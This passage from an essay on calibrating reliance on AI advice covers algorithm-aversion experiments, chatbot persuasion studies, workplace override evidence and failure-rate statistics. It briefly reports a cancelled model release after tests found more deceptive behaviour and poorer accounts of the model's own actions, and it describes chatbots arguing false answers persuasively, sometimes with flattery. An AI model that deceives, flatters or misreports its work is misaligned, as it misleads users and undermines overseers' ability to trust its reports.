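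People gave the model the most weight on average when they were allowed to adjust its forecasts the least, because almost as many people chose to use it as under looser limits, and their forecasts stayed closer to the model's. A firm that wants employees to use a good model could let them correct it within narrow limits. It would also have to tell them how narrow the limits are, as the researchers did, since a limit of 2 percentiles leaves employees little power to override the model.

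In another group, participants saw every forecast from the model and could use it as much as they liked. In an airline version of the task, their final answers differed from the model's by 2.6 ranks on average, compared with 7.9 for people who hadn't seen its forecasts. That implies they gave the model a weight of about 67 percent. Given the average errors of the model and of unaided participants, the warranted weight would be about 76 percent if the two sets of errors were uncorrelated, and higher if they were correlated. These participants were fairly close to the best weight, even though other people avoid models when they have to rely on either the model or themselves entirely. Seeing the model's number before forming their own opinion probably helped.

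In these experiments, the researchers told participants the model's average error but did not let them watch it forecast. In some studies, including one by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach in 2019, people relied more on a system described as more accurate. An announced figure can summarise thousands of cases, while someone watching the system sees only a handful, which may be unrepresentative. But people have to believe the figure, and one from a supplier's own tests may not apply to the cases they decide.

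In another study, participants made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done and chose a method for the next ten. Those who had been allowed to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to believe it forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again. The draft's abstract also lists greater tolerance of the model's errors, but the accepted version's abstract does not.

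### Why a better average may not persuade

A manager who cares most about getting some forecasts almost exactly right may reject an AI whose average error is smaller than hers. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine experiments with 4,820 participants, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, and found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* gives the example of a forecast that is off by 2, which feels further from a perfect forecast than a forecast off by 12 feels from one off by 10.

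Suppose an AI's forecasts are always off by 9 points, while a manager's are off by 1 point half the time and by 21 points the other half. The manager's average error is 11 points, so the AI is more accurate on average. But if people's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, it is 3 for every AI forecast and averages (1 + 4.6) / 2 = 2.8 for the manager's. These people prefer the manager because they accept her large errors in exchange for forecasts that are nearly right half the time.

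The formulas for warranted weight square the errors, which makes large misses count more, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti describe people as less sensitive to each additional unit of error as the error grows. People who respond this way would give the AI a different weight from the one the formulas recommend, even if they knew its accuracy perfectly. That weight is a mistake only if their organisation cares about large errors. For example, someone who wins a prize only for an exact answer should prefer the more erratic forecaster.

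People are more reluctant to use a better algorithm in unpredictable areas, because even the best method can't often come close to the right answer. Dietvorst and Bharti gave participants an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy and varied how predictable the task was. Participants were more likely to choose their own forecasts when the task was less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

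The hope of a perfect forecast can't fully explain the 2015 results. In the larger airline study, participants in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among those who believed this, 63 percent chose the model if they had not seen its forecasts, compared with 55 percent if they had.

A performance target might lead people to reject an algorithm that forecasts better than they do. Chicago Booth describes another study in which participants expected an algorithm to beat their own forecasts but stayed with their own after learning that it usually missed their performance goal. They judged the algorithm against that goal when they should have compared it with themselves. Seeing a model err would then count against it even if the alternative is worse. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, continues this work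 and argues that people care more about being right than about minimising their expected error.

When a firm introduces an AI, reducing its typical error from 10 points to 9 may therefore do little to persuade employees to rely on it. The improvement could be worth a lot over thousands of decisions, but an employee who sees only twenty will notice that most are still wrong.

### Chatbots with good and bad records

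Unlike a statistical model, which only gives a number, a chatbot can explain its answer and argue for it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how a language model's record affects people who discuss questions with it.

Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each. The advisor was usually a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against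 the participant's original answer.

The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means they saw the right answer after each earlier conversation.

| Question in the fifth conversation | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were very unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were very unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
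| One they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One they were confidently right about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, participants followed the helpful assistant more than the unhelpful one, by 34 points on questions they were unsure about and 46 points on questions they were sure about. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from one experiment with 420 students. Researchers assigned feedback at random in that experiment, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

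A good record also makes people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. On questions that participants were confidently right about, the assistant always argued for a false answer. It talked 67 percent of participants out of the right answer when feedback had confirmed its four earlier successes, compared with 38 percent when it had the same four successes but participants got no feedback.

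The 67 percent may still have acted sensibly. Suppose someone starts out trusting the assistant as much as if she had seen it get seven cases out of ten right, as in the earlier example of a firm. After it gets four out of four right, her estimate of its accuracy rises to 11/14, or 79 percent. She should keep her own answer only if it is more than 79 percent likely to be right. Participants said they were about 95 percent sure, but across the study 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong, so the assistant's record was a better guide than their confidence.

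After four errors in four answers, the same person's estimate would fall to 7/14, or 50 percent, which makes the assistant's advice worthless to her. If she had started by expecting five right answers in ten, it would fall to 36 percent, and she would do better to choose the opposite answer. Participants who were very unsure still followed the unhelpful assistant 61 percent of the time. The rate expected by chance was about 40 percent, because unsure people sometimes change their answers anyway.

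Participants' ratings of the assistant also differed from their behavior. Those who had seen the unhelpful assistant's errors rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 but still followed it in most of those final conversations. A survey alone would therefore have understated how much weight they gave it.

### Judging an AI without the right answers

Participants without feedback noticed some of the false claims. In the early conversations of the experiment with 420 students, they accepted the assistant's answer 81 percent of the time when it was true and disagreed with theirs, and 48 percent of the time when it was false. Although they had resisted the unhelpful assistant earlier, in the fifth conversation they followed it about as often as others followed the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude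 that the assistant was unreliable.

In some earlier experiments, people did learn an adviser's quality without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked participants to guess the dates of historical events, a task in which a poor adviser may suggest a date that is obviously centuries off. An answer to a two-choice question reveals much less about the adviser's quality, and a chatbot can support a wrong answer with a plausible explanation.

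Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that when people had no feedback, they trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. This cue can work well for someone who is usually right. Suppose a manager is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no cases and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. An AI with 90 percent accuracy will agree with her in 74 percent of cases, and one with 60 percent accuracy in only 56 percent, so she can identify the better AI by how often each agrees with her.

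If she is right only half the time, both AIs will agree with her in 50 percent of cases, and she learns nothing. If she is right 30 percent of the time, the better AI will agree with her in 34 percent of cases and the worse one in 46 percent, so she will trust the wrong one. Agreement also makes an AI look better than it is when the AI tends to make the same mistakes as she does.

Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this cue. In the first four conversations, the assistant agreed with participants half the time whatever its record, and participants' own answers were wrong half the time. Their results therefore apply best to people who ask an AI about things they know little about. An experienced recruiter might detect a bad AI without being told which hires turned out well, though she could also mistake an AI that shares her prejudices for a good one.

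### Hints, human advisers and persuasion

In the experiment with 420 students, some participants received only a one-line hint naming one answer as correct. With feedback, they followed helpful hints 25 percent of the time in the final round and unhelpful ones 6 percent, compared with 19 and 16 percent without feedback. Conversation had more influence overall than hints (42 percent compared with 17), but the effect of the record was not clearly larger in conversation. People may learn whether a source is usually right without anything like a relationship with the chatbot.

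A further experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. All participants received feedback but were not told whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot. In the final conversation, they followed a chatbot with a helpful record 90 percent of the time and one with a mixed record 55 percent of the time. They followed human advisers with those records 51 and 45 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

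The human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand, which may be why a good record helped them so little. Even when they argued for the right answer, 35 percent of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5 percent of the chatbot's. An expert human adviser might have benefited more from a good record.

Exploratory analyses also found that a chatbot was more likely to succeed if it flattered the participant in its first message. The researchers didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, people could give an AI more weight in a decision for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not.

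Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the exchange lasted only five short conversations. When the assistants argued for false answers, they were following instructions rather than making mistakes. People with money at stake, or months of experience with one system, might respond differently.

### Whether errors count for more than successes

An error should lower a person's estimate of a good AI's accuracy more than a success raises it. Suppose a manager expects an AI to be right 80 percent of the time. A success is roughly what she expected, so it should change her estimate only a little, while an error is a surprise. Under the simple updating rule for records, an expectation p that counts as much as n past cases rises by (1 − p) / (n + 1) after a success and falls by p / (n + 1) after an error. At 80 percent, an error lowers the estimate four times as much as a success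 raises it. At 50 percent, the two changes are the same size.

To find a bias against AI, researchers would need to show that errors count for even more than this. The conversations with feedback allow a rough comparison, and the table shows how often participants adopted the chatbot's answer when it differed from their own.

| Chatbot's record | First conversation | Later conversation | Change |
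|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (123 students) | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| Always right (420 students) | 74% | 90% | +16 points |
| Always right (GPT-5) | 74% | 90% | +16 points |
| Half right (123 students) | 77% | 54% | −23 points |
| Half right (GPT-5) | 74% | 55% | −19 points |
| Always wrong (123 students) | 56% | 35% | −21 points |
| Always wrong (420 students) | 61% | 42% | −19 points |

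The later conversation is the fourth for the students and the fifth for GPT-5. In both rows, the starting figure for GPT-5 comes from the group with the mixed record, because its first claims were true or false at random. The groups are small and the comparisons are exploratory. The two trends among the 420 students are not statistically significant.

People followed the chatbots 19 to 21 percentage points less often after an unbroken run of errors, and 15 or 16 points more often after an unbroken run of successes. The difference is modest, and some of it reflects a ceiling, since a chatbot that people already follow 80 percent of the time can gain at most 20 points. The chatbots that were right half the time are better evidence that errors count for more than successes, because they lost about as much as the ones that were always wrong. But participants trusted the chatbots heavily at the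 start, so this drop may have occurred because two right answers out of four was much worse than they expected.

The 2015 studies can't separate the two effects, because every participant who watched the model saw both good and bad forecasts. But as in the later experiments, seeing a record changed people's view of an AI more than their view of a person. In 2015 people thought less of the model afterwards, because its record was worse than they had imagined. In the GPT-5 experiment, people thought more of the chatbot after seeing a good record and less of it after seeing a mixed one.

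Experience has also increased the use of algorithms in some experiments, including those with repeated decisions, feedback and pay (Filiz and colleagues, 2021) and those with algorithms that visibly improved (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021). Improvement may matter because participants in the 2015 studies thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes. If a system seems able to learn, a past error is weaker evidence of its future accuracy.

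Most of these experiments were too short to show how much weight people would eventually give the AI. Dietvorst and his co-authors measured one choice after 10 or 15 rounds, and the chatbot experiments had only four conversations before the last one. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues had 30 rounds with feedback and came close to giving the AI the right weight, but they had learned in advance that its probabilities were reliable.

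## Evidence from workplaces where AI is in use

Employers rarely record what an employee would have decided before she saw an AI's recommendation, so researchers usually can't calculate a weight of advice at work. But employers often record whether she overrode the recommendation, and sometimes by how much. Researchers can use these records to check whether decisions were better or worse when people had more freedom to override, or used it more. Much of this evidence comes from scoring and forecasting algorithms that are simpler than the AI systems of 2026.

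### Overruling a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score, with green for the most promising. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

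The test contained useful information. Employees hired after a location introduced it stayed about 25 percent longer than earlier hires, after controlling for differences between locations and periods. Longer stays matter to these firms because the median worker left after only 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training.

The researchers then measured how often managers went against the test. For each applicant hired, they counted one exception for every unhired applicant with a better rating (green is better than yellow, and yellow is better than red). They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each makes four exceptions, because she has chosen a yellow applicant over four greens. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, the maximum, so her exception rate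 is 40 percent.

The average rate was 22 percent. Someone who ignored the scores and picked at random would have a rate of about 32 percent in a pool with the average mix of scores and the average share of applicants hired. By this measure, managers were closer to ignoring the test than to following it completely. The true rate of overruling was probably somewhat lower, because the data don't include job offers and so don't distinguish green applicants who turned down an offer from those the manager passed over.

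A high exception rate is hard to judge by itself. Hoffman and colleagues model a manager who cares partly about an applicant's value to the firm and partly about other qualities, such as shared interests or traits she wrongly believes predict good work. She will make more exceptions to the test if she learns more from interviews or cares more about these other qualities. Her hires should be better than those of managers who follow the test if her exceptions come from what she learns in interviews, and worse if they come from her concern for the other qualities.

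Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was about 10 percentage points higher hired people whose stays were about 6 percent shorter. Locations where managers made more exceptions also gained less from the test. At a location with an average exception rate, the test lengthened stays by about 26 percent. The estimates imply a gain of about 45 percent where the rate was one standard deviation lower, and only 9 percent where it was one standard deviation higher.

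Managers could have had good reason to make exceptions if the green applicants they passed over were unusually weak. Some passed-over applicants were hired from the same pool in a later month, so the researchers could compare them with the people hired first. Passed-over greens stayed in the job about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 percent longer than those reds.

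The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which might have been a reason to accept shorter stays. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires.

The study didn't randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The result also doesn't show that firms should ban exceptions. If four of a manager's ten exceptions are well informed and six are mistakes, a ban would lose the four good ones. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their exceptions had been mistakes.

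### Overriding a stocking system

Field experiments can avoid having to compare different managers. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a retailer of car replacement parts, where merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes it as a randomised trial with the corporate buyers who handle stocking. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining products.

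A later experiment had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare parts retail chain change the sales forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92 percent on average compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

The difference may be due to what the merchants could change. In the 2020 experiment they overrode the tool's decisions, while in the 2025 one they changed a forecast and the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. A merchant may know that demand for a part is about to rise without knowing how many each store should hold. But the experiments may have differed in other ways, and only a trial comparing both kinds of override at one company could show whether this explanation is right.

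Almost all of the profit gain from merchants' adjustments in the 2025 experiment came from a small part of the product range. The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues divides the 17,476 products into ten equal groups by gross margin (unit sales times the profit margin per unit). The last column of the table shows each group's contribution to the total gain.

| Products ranked by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Share of the gain from adjustments |
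|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 62% | 66% |
| Second tenth | 21% | 31% |
| Third tenth | 8% | 10% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 6% | 2% |
| Bottom four tenths | 3% | −9% |

If merchants had adjusted only the top three tenths, the gain would have been about 7 percent larger, and they would have done less than a third of the reviewing. The researchers found this cutoff in the same data they used to measure the gain, so a company that applied it to next year's products might benefit less.

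Among established products, the merchants changed forecasts almost as often in the lower half by margin (79 percent) as in the upper half (82 percent), but the changes raised profits only in the upper half. An override rate alone can exaggerate how much people distrust an algorithm. The merchants changed about four forecasts in five, but the average change was only about 17 percent for the high-margin products and 13 percent for the others.

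The appendix also explains when an adjustment makes forecasts more accurate. Setting aside any consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, it uses this formula:

variance of final error = variance of algorithm's error + variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower the algorithm's forecasts where they were too high and raise them where they were too low. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance term removed 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,768. If the merchants had known less, the same adjustments could have made the forecasts worse, even if most of them were in the right direction.

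By the same numbers, the merchants gave their own judgement nearly the right weight on average. Scaling every adjustment to about 87 percent of its actual size would have reduced the variance the most, but only by 1,806 instead of 1,768. Their main weakness was in choosing which products to adjust.

### New products and long-range forecasts

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, varied how much say people had in forecasting at a multinational consumer goods company. The company supplied a large Chinese online retailer and used machine learning to forecast weekly demand for 1,888 products. The forecasting process had six steps. For 873 randomly chosen products, the AI handled all six steps alone. For 746, people could intervene in two steps, adjusting how demand was divided between regions and how much weight to give the company's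 own forecast compared with the retailer's. For the other 269, people took part in all six steps.

The table shows the average forecast error, as a percentage of demand, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as price and product category. New products had been on the market for less than six months.

| Product and forecast | AI alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
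|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

Compared with the AI alone, full human involvement more than doubled the forecast error for new products and halved it for established products 13 weeks ahead. For established products two weeks ahead, full involvement did no better than the AI alone, while involvement in two steps cut the error by 39 percent. A company that wanted one rule for all its forecasts might choose involvement in two steps, because it was significantly better than the AI alone for established products, and its differences from the AI for new products, in either direction, could be due to chance.

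Revilla and colleagues suggest that over short periods people mistake random changes in sales for trends. Over longer periods they rely more on the long-term average and can use what they know about a product's life cycle, which helps only if the product has enough history.

That explanation doesn't account for the AI's larger errors on established products. These are supposed to be easier to predict, but when forecasting 13 weeks ahead, the AI alone had an error of 159 percent for them and 105 percent for new products. People may have helped so much with established products because the AI was doing badly on them.

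The random assignment lasted 50 weeks, but the results come only from the last week, in April 2020, when the early COVID-19 pandemic may have made demand unusual. The group with full human involvement was small because the researchers capped its size to limit the extra work for the company's 15 forecasters. If about a quarter of that group's products were new, as in the whole sample, the very large errors for new products come from only about 70 products.

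These results seem to conflict with those from the spare parts retailers, where people helped most with growing products. In the 2025 experiment, merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error for growing products from 5.98 to 2.35 and left it almost unchanged for established ones. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of another dataset from a large retailer, also reports that managers can improve forecasts by selectively overriding a model when historical data are limited or uncertainty is high.

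A product's age is probably a poor guide to how much weight to give people's judgment. People can improve a decision only if they know something the algorithm doesn't. The forecasting system in China already received data on planned promotions and the retailer's own demand signals, so its forecasters may have had little to add about a new product. The merchants may have had information about growing products that their algorithm lacked. The studies also used different definitions, since a product with growing sales may be more than six months old.

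### Salespeople and loan officers

Advice can improve decisions even when the AI knows less than the person receiving it. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, researchers modelled the past pricing of each salesperson at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. While preparing a quote, salespeople were shown the price from their own model. Profit on these quotes was 11 percent higher than on quotes in a control group.

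The model lacked some of what the salesperson knew, such as information nobody had entered in a computer. But it applied her usual pricing policy consistently, whereas people's judgement varies from day to day. The researchers estimated that the model's price would have been more profitable in most cases. The 11 percent is the effect of showing salespeople the model's price, so we can't tell from it how much weight they gave that price.

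People and AI together seem to have got better results than either alone at a Chinese microlending company. *Better together*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes field experiments by Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang at the company. The table shows the share of loans that borrowers failed to repay when the decision used about 70 pieces of information on each applicant, including online shopping and phone use.

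| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Loan officers alone | 10.6% |
| AI alone | 5.2% |
| Loan officers who saw the AI's advice and an explanation | 3.1% |

In the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and her co-authors, people working with an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two. In Lu and Zhang's study, the AI's default rate was half the loan officers' rate, but adding the officers still seemed to help. Lu and Zhang think explanations and a large amount of information made the officers think harder.

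The loan officers also reduced a gender bias in the AI's decisions. The AI treated online gaming activity as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they are more likely to play. When officers were given explanations, they tended to reconsider such cases. A lender that cares about fair treatment might therefore give its officers' judgment some weight even if it didn't make the predictions more accurate.

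### The outcome of the rejected option

A default rate covers only approved loans, so it can fall because a lender chooses borrowers better or because it approves fewer of them. Suppose an AI approves 500 applicants, 26 of whom would default, a rate of 5.2 percent. If loan officers then reject 50 of the 500, including 12 who would have defaulted, the rate falls to 14 in 450, or 3.1 percent, the same as in the experiment. But the officers have turned away 38 people who would have repaid. Whether the lender is better off depends on how much it loses on a default and earns on a repaid loan.

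Most records of overrides have the same gap. When a manager hires someone against an AI's recommendation, the firm learns how that person performs but not how the AI's choice would have performed. If the new employee does well, the manager may conclude that she was right to override the AI, although the other applicant might have done better.

Hoffman and colleagues could fill part of this gap because some passed-over applicants got jobs later, but experiments can fill more of it. A company can measure how much its managers' overrides help or hurt by randomly choosing which ones to put into effect, then comparing the results. A retailer can do this with prices far more easily than an employer can with job applicants. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure how managers' interventions affect results at Zalando, a European online retailer where algorithms price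 the vast majority of products and managers can override them.

Forecasts are even easier to check, because actual sales show how far off both the original and the adjusted figures were, unless the product sold out. But Kesavan and colleagues found in 2025 that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily increase profit, so a company that sets an AI's weight by its forecast errors could still choose the wrong weight for its business.

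### How reliance changes with time

Most of these studies measure the effect of human involvement over one period, and few show whether the same people give an AI more weight as its record grows. In the hiring firms, the test's effect on how long employees stayed seemed to grow in the quarters after its introduction. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers may have needed time to learn how to use the scores, but the growth could also have come from other people involved in hiring. The effects were also smaller when the analysis included only locations that hired in each of the four quarters before and after the test was introduced.

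More direct evidence comes from *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's study of a system that recommended prices to managers at the clothing retailer Zara. Managers could override the recommendations. According to IESE Business School, the data covered seven sales campaigns. Most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when there were too many to check. Zara then revised its dashboards to give managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned. Those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more.

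This fits the laboratory finding that people respond to an AI's record when they get feedback. However, managers who override unusually often in one campaign tend to do so less in the next even if nothing changes, so the new dashboards may not explain all of the improvement. The managers' earlier behaviour is also a reason to interpret override rates cautiously, since a busy manager may override a recommendation without having had time to judge whether it is wrong.

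The change has been faster in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

The 26 percent measures how much of the work Claude leads under human supervision, not how much weight its conclusions carry in decisions. The figure would be the same whether its supervisors rejected many of those conclusions or approved nearly all of them.

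The rise from under 1 percent may have happened because Claude improved, staff learned how to use it, or Anthropic did more of the kind of work that suits it. Suppose a team gives an AI all of its routine tasks and none of its difficult ones. If routine tasks grow from 30 to 60 percent of the work, the AI's share doubles, even though nobody's opinion of it has improved. To separate these causes, a company would have to follow the same people over time, give them comparable tasks, and keep the model the same.

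### Choices by employees and rules set by the company

Employees usually choose which cases to hand to an AI, and this affects how well they and the AI appear to do. If they hand over only easy cases, the AI's results will look excellent and their own will look poor. If they override the AI only when they have strong information, their overrides will look excellent, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if they overrode it more often. Randomly assigning products, as in the Chinese forecasting experiment, removes much of this problem, although forecasters could still decide how much attention to give each product.

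People may also override an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers' discretion can harm results when stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives influence their decisions. For example, a buyer who orders more of a part to please an important supplier may still think the algorithm's forecast is good.

Counting only changes to the recommended quantity can miss some overrides. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic ordering for shops, found that store managers changed the timing of orders as well as the quantities. They postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. A manager who orders the recommended quantity a week late has still overridden the system, and the delay could leave shelves empty.

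In many companies, most employees don't get to choose how much weight to give AI. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a car parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts, of which an average store can stock about 25,000. A predictive model helps decide which parts go to thousands of stores, and only a handful of managers may override it. Shop employees have to sell the parts it selects even if they think the model is terrible.

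Companies have reasons to let some people override an algorithm even when it is usually better. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an unsupervised pricing algorithm that led to a textbook being priced at $23 million, and another error that put thousands of products on sale for a penny and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A company might let its managers override only to prevent mistakes like these. Its override rate would then be close to zero, whether or not the managers trusted the algorithm.

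## When a good record justifies more weight and when it does not

The argument for giving an AI more weight as its record grows has three premises:

1. A joint decision should be as accurate as possible.
2. An AI's record on a task predicts how accurate it will be on that task in future.
3. The more accurate a party is likely to be, the more weight it should have.

If all three are true, an AI that keeps doing well should get more weight than it had before anyone knew how good it was. Once its record is long enough to show how accurate it is, another hundred cases at the same accuracy should change its weight little. Even a good record can justify lowering the weight if it falls short of what was expected. A firm that set the AI's weight expecting 95 percent accuracy should lower it after seeing 90 percent over several hundred cases.

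### Accuracy compared with the person's

The third premise holds only if it refers to accuracy relative to the other party's. Suppose an AI's accuracy on yes-or-no decisions rises from 85 to 90 percent, while the manager's rises from 80 to 88 percent because she has been learning from the AI's explanations. Under log-odds weighting for independent voters, the AI's share of the total weight should fall from 56 to 52 percent, even though its accuracy has improved. A firm therefore has to keep a record of the manager's judgements as well as the AI's.

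Giving an AI more weight can also make the person's judgement worse. The fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, and a manager who knows her view counts for only 20 percent may stop preparing for interviews. Her accuracy then drops, the AI looks even better by comparison, and the firm raises the AI's weight again. The firm could detect this by having her decide some cases without the AI and tracking how often she is right.

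A firm can let an AI decide more cases alone instead of raising its share in every decision. Agarwal and colleagues derive a rule for this from a single curve, which shows how accurate people are at each level of the AI's confidence when they can see that confidence. If the AI's confidence is calibrated, it should decide alone wherever its confidence is higher than people's accuracy. For example, the AI should decide when it is 90 percent sure and people who see this get 85 percent of such cases right, but people should decide when it is 55 percent sure and they get 65 percent right. A better model is confident more often, so the same rule gives it more cases.

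### A new model or harder cases

A record describes the model that produced it, and a new version can be better at some things and worse at others. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release after internal tests. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. A firm that gave such a version as much weight as its predecessor would be relying on a record that no longer applied.

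The old record is still evidence about the new version if the two versions are similar. A firm can start from the old record but count it as far fewer cases. Suppose the old version got 270 of 300 decisions right and the new one gets 30 of its first 40. If the firm counts the old record in full, it estimates the new version's accuracy at 300/340, or 88 percent, which is barely below the old version's 90 percent. If it counts the old record as only 20 cases, 18 of them correct, the estimate is 48/60, or 80 percent. The firm could also test the new version on old cases whose outcomes it already knows. This is quicker than waiting for new outcomes, but it overstates the new version's accuracy if its training data included the old ones.

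An AI's success can also change the cases it gets. A firm pleased with an AI's work on simple insurance claims will probably give it complicated ones next. Suppose the AI is right on 95 percent of simple claims and 70 percent of complicated ones. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent when complicated claims make up a fifth of its work and 80 percent when they make up three-fifths, although the AI hasn't changed. A claims handler who is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds was always better than the AI at complicated claims, and with the new mix she is also more accurate overall.

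Firms can deal with this by keeping a separate record for each kind of case, but each record is then shorter. A firm with 300 checked claims, of which 15 were complicated, knows very little about how the AI handles complicated ones. Even if the AI got all 15 right, its true error rate on them could plausibly be as high as 18 percent.

### What 300 cases without a failure show

To find that limit, statisticians ask how often an AI could fail and still have a reasonable chance of a perfect record. If it fails in a proportion p of cases, and the failures are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

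highest plausible failure rate = 3 / n

This is the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1 percent. (For very short records the rule is slightly too pessimistic. It gives 20 percent for the 15 complicated claims, when the exact figure is 18.)

A failure rate of 1 percent is excellent if a failure costs about as much as a success gains. But suppose one failure costs 500 times what a success gains. A payment company that earns 0.2 percent on each transaction, and loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent one, is in this position. If a success is worth 1, then:

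average result per case = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 500

The company breaks even when p is 1/501, or about 0.2 percent.

| True failure rate | Average result per case | Chance of no failure in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.5 | 74% |
| 0.2% | 0 | 55% |
| 0.4% | −1.0 | 30% |
| 1% | −4.0 | 5% |

If an AI fails in 0.4 percent of cases, the company loses, on average, as much per transaction as it earns on a successful one. Such an AI still has a 30 percent chance of handling 300 cases without a failure. The company would need about 1,500 cases without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below the break-even point.

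The 1 percent figure is the pessimistic end of the range. The company could instead use its best estimate, which depends on what it believed beforehand. If it thought every failure rate equally likely, its estimate after 300 flawless cases is 1/302, or 0.33 percent, and it should still expect to lose money. It would need about 500 flawless cases to expect to break even. A company with good evidence from elsewhere that the rate is far below 0.2 percent could reasonably rely on the AI sooner.

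An employee with 300 flawless cases could also have a failure rate of 1 percent. If the company trusts her after 300 cases, it needs a reason to ask more of the AI. One reason is that a single flaw in an AI that handles every payment can cause the same failure many times in a day. The rule of three assumes independent failures, so it understates this danger.

The company can also reduce what a failure costs instead of waiting for a longer record. If a person has to approve every large payment, the worst failure might cost 50 times what a success gains instead of 500. The break-even failure rate is then about 2 percent, and roughly 150 flawless cases are enough to be confident that the AI's rate is lower. The company could also test the AI on several hundred staged frauds, and would learn more about this kind of failure from them than from the same number of ordinary payments.

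### When nobody checks the cases the machine clears

The payment company eventually finds out about most frauds, but some decision-makers learn the truth only when they act. A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient was ill. If she sends the patient home, she may never hear. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision-maker in this position and show that she may never find out whether a machine is better than she is, however many cases she sees. It happens like this:

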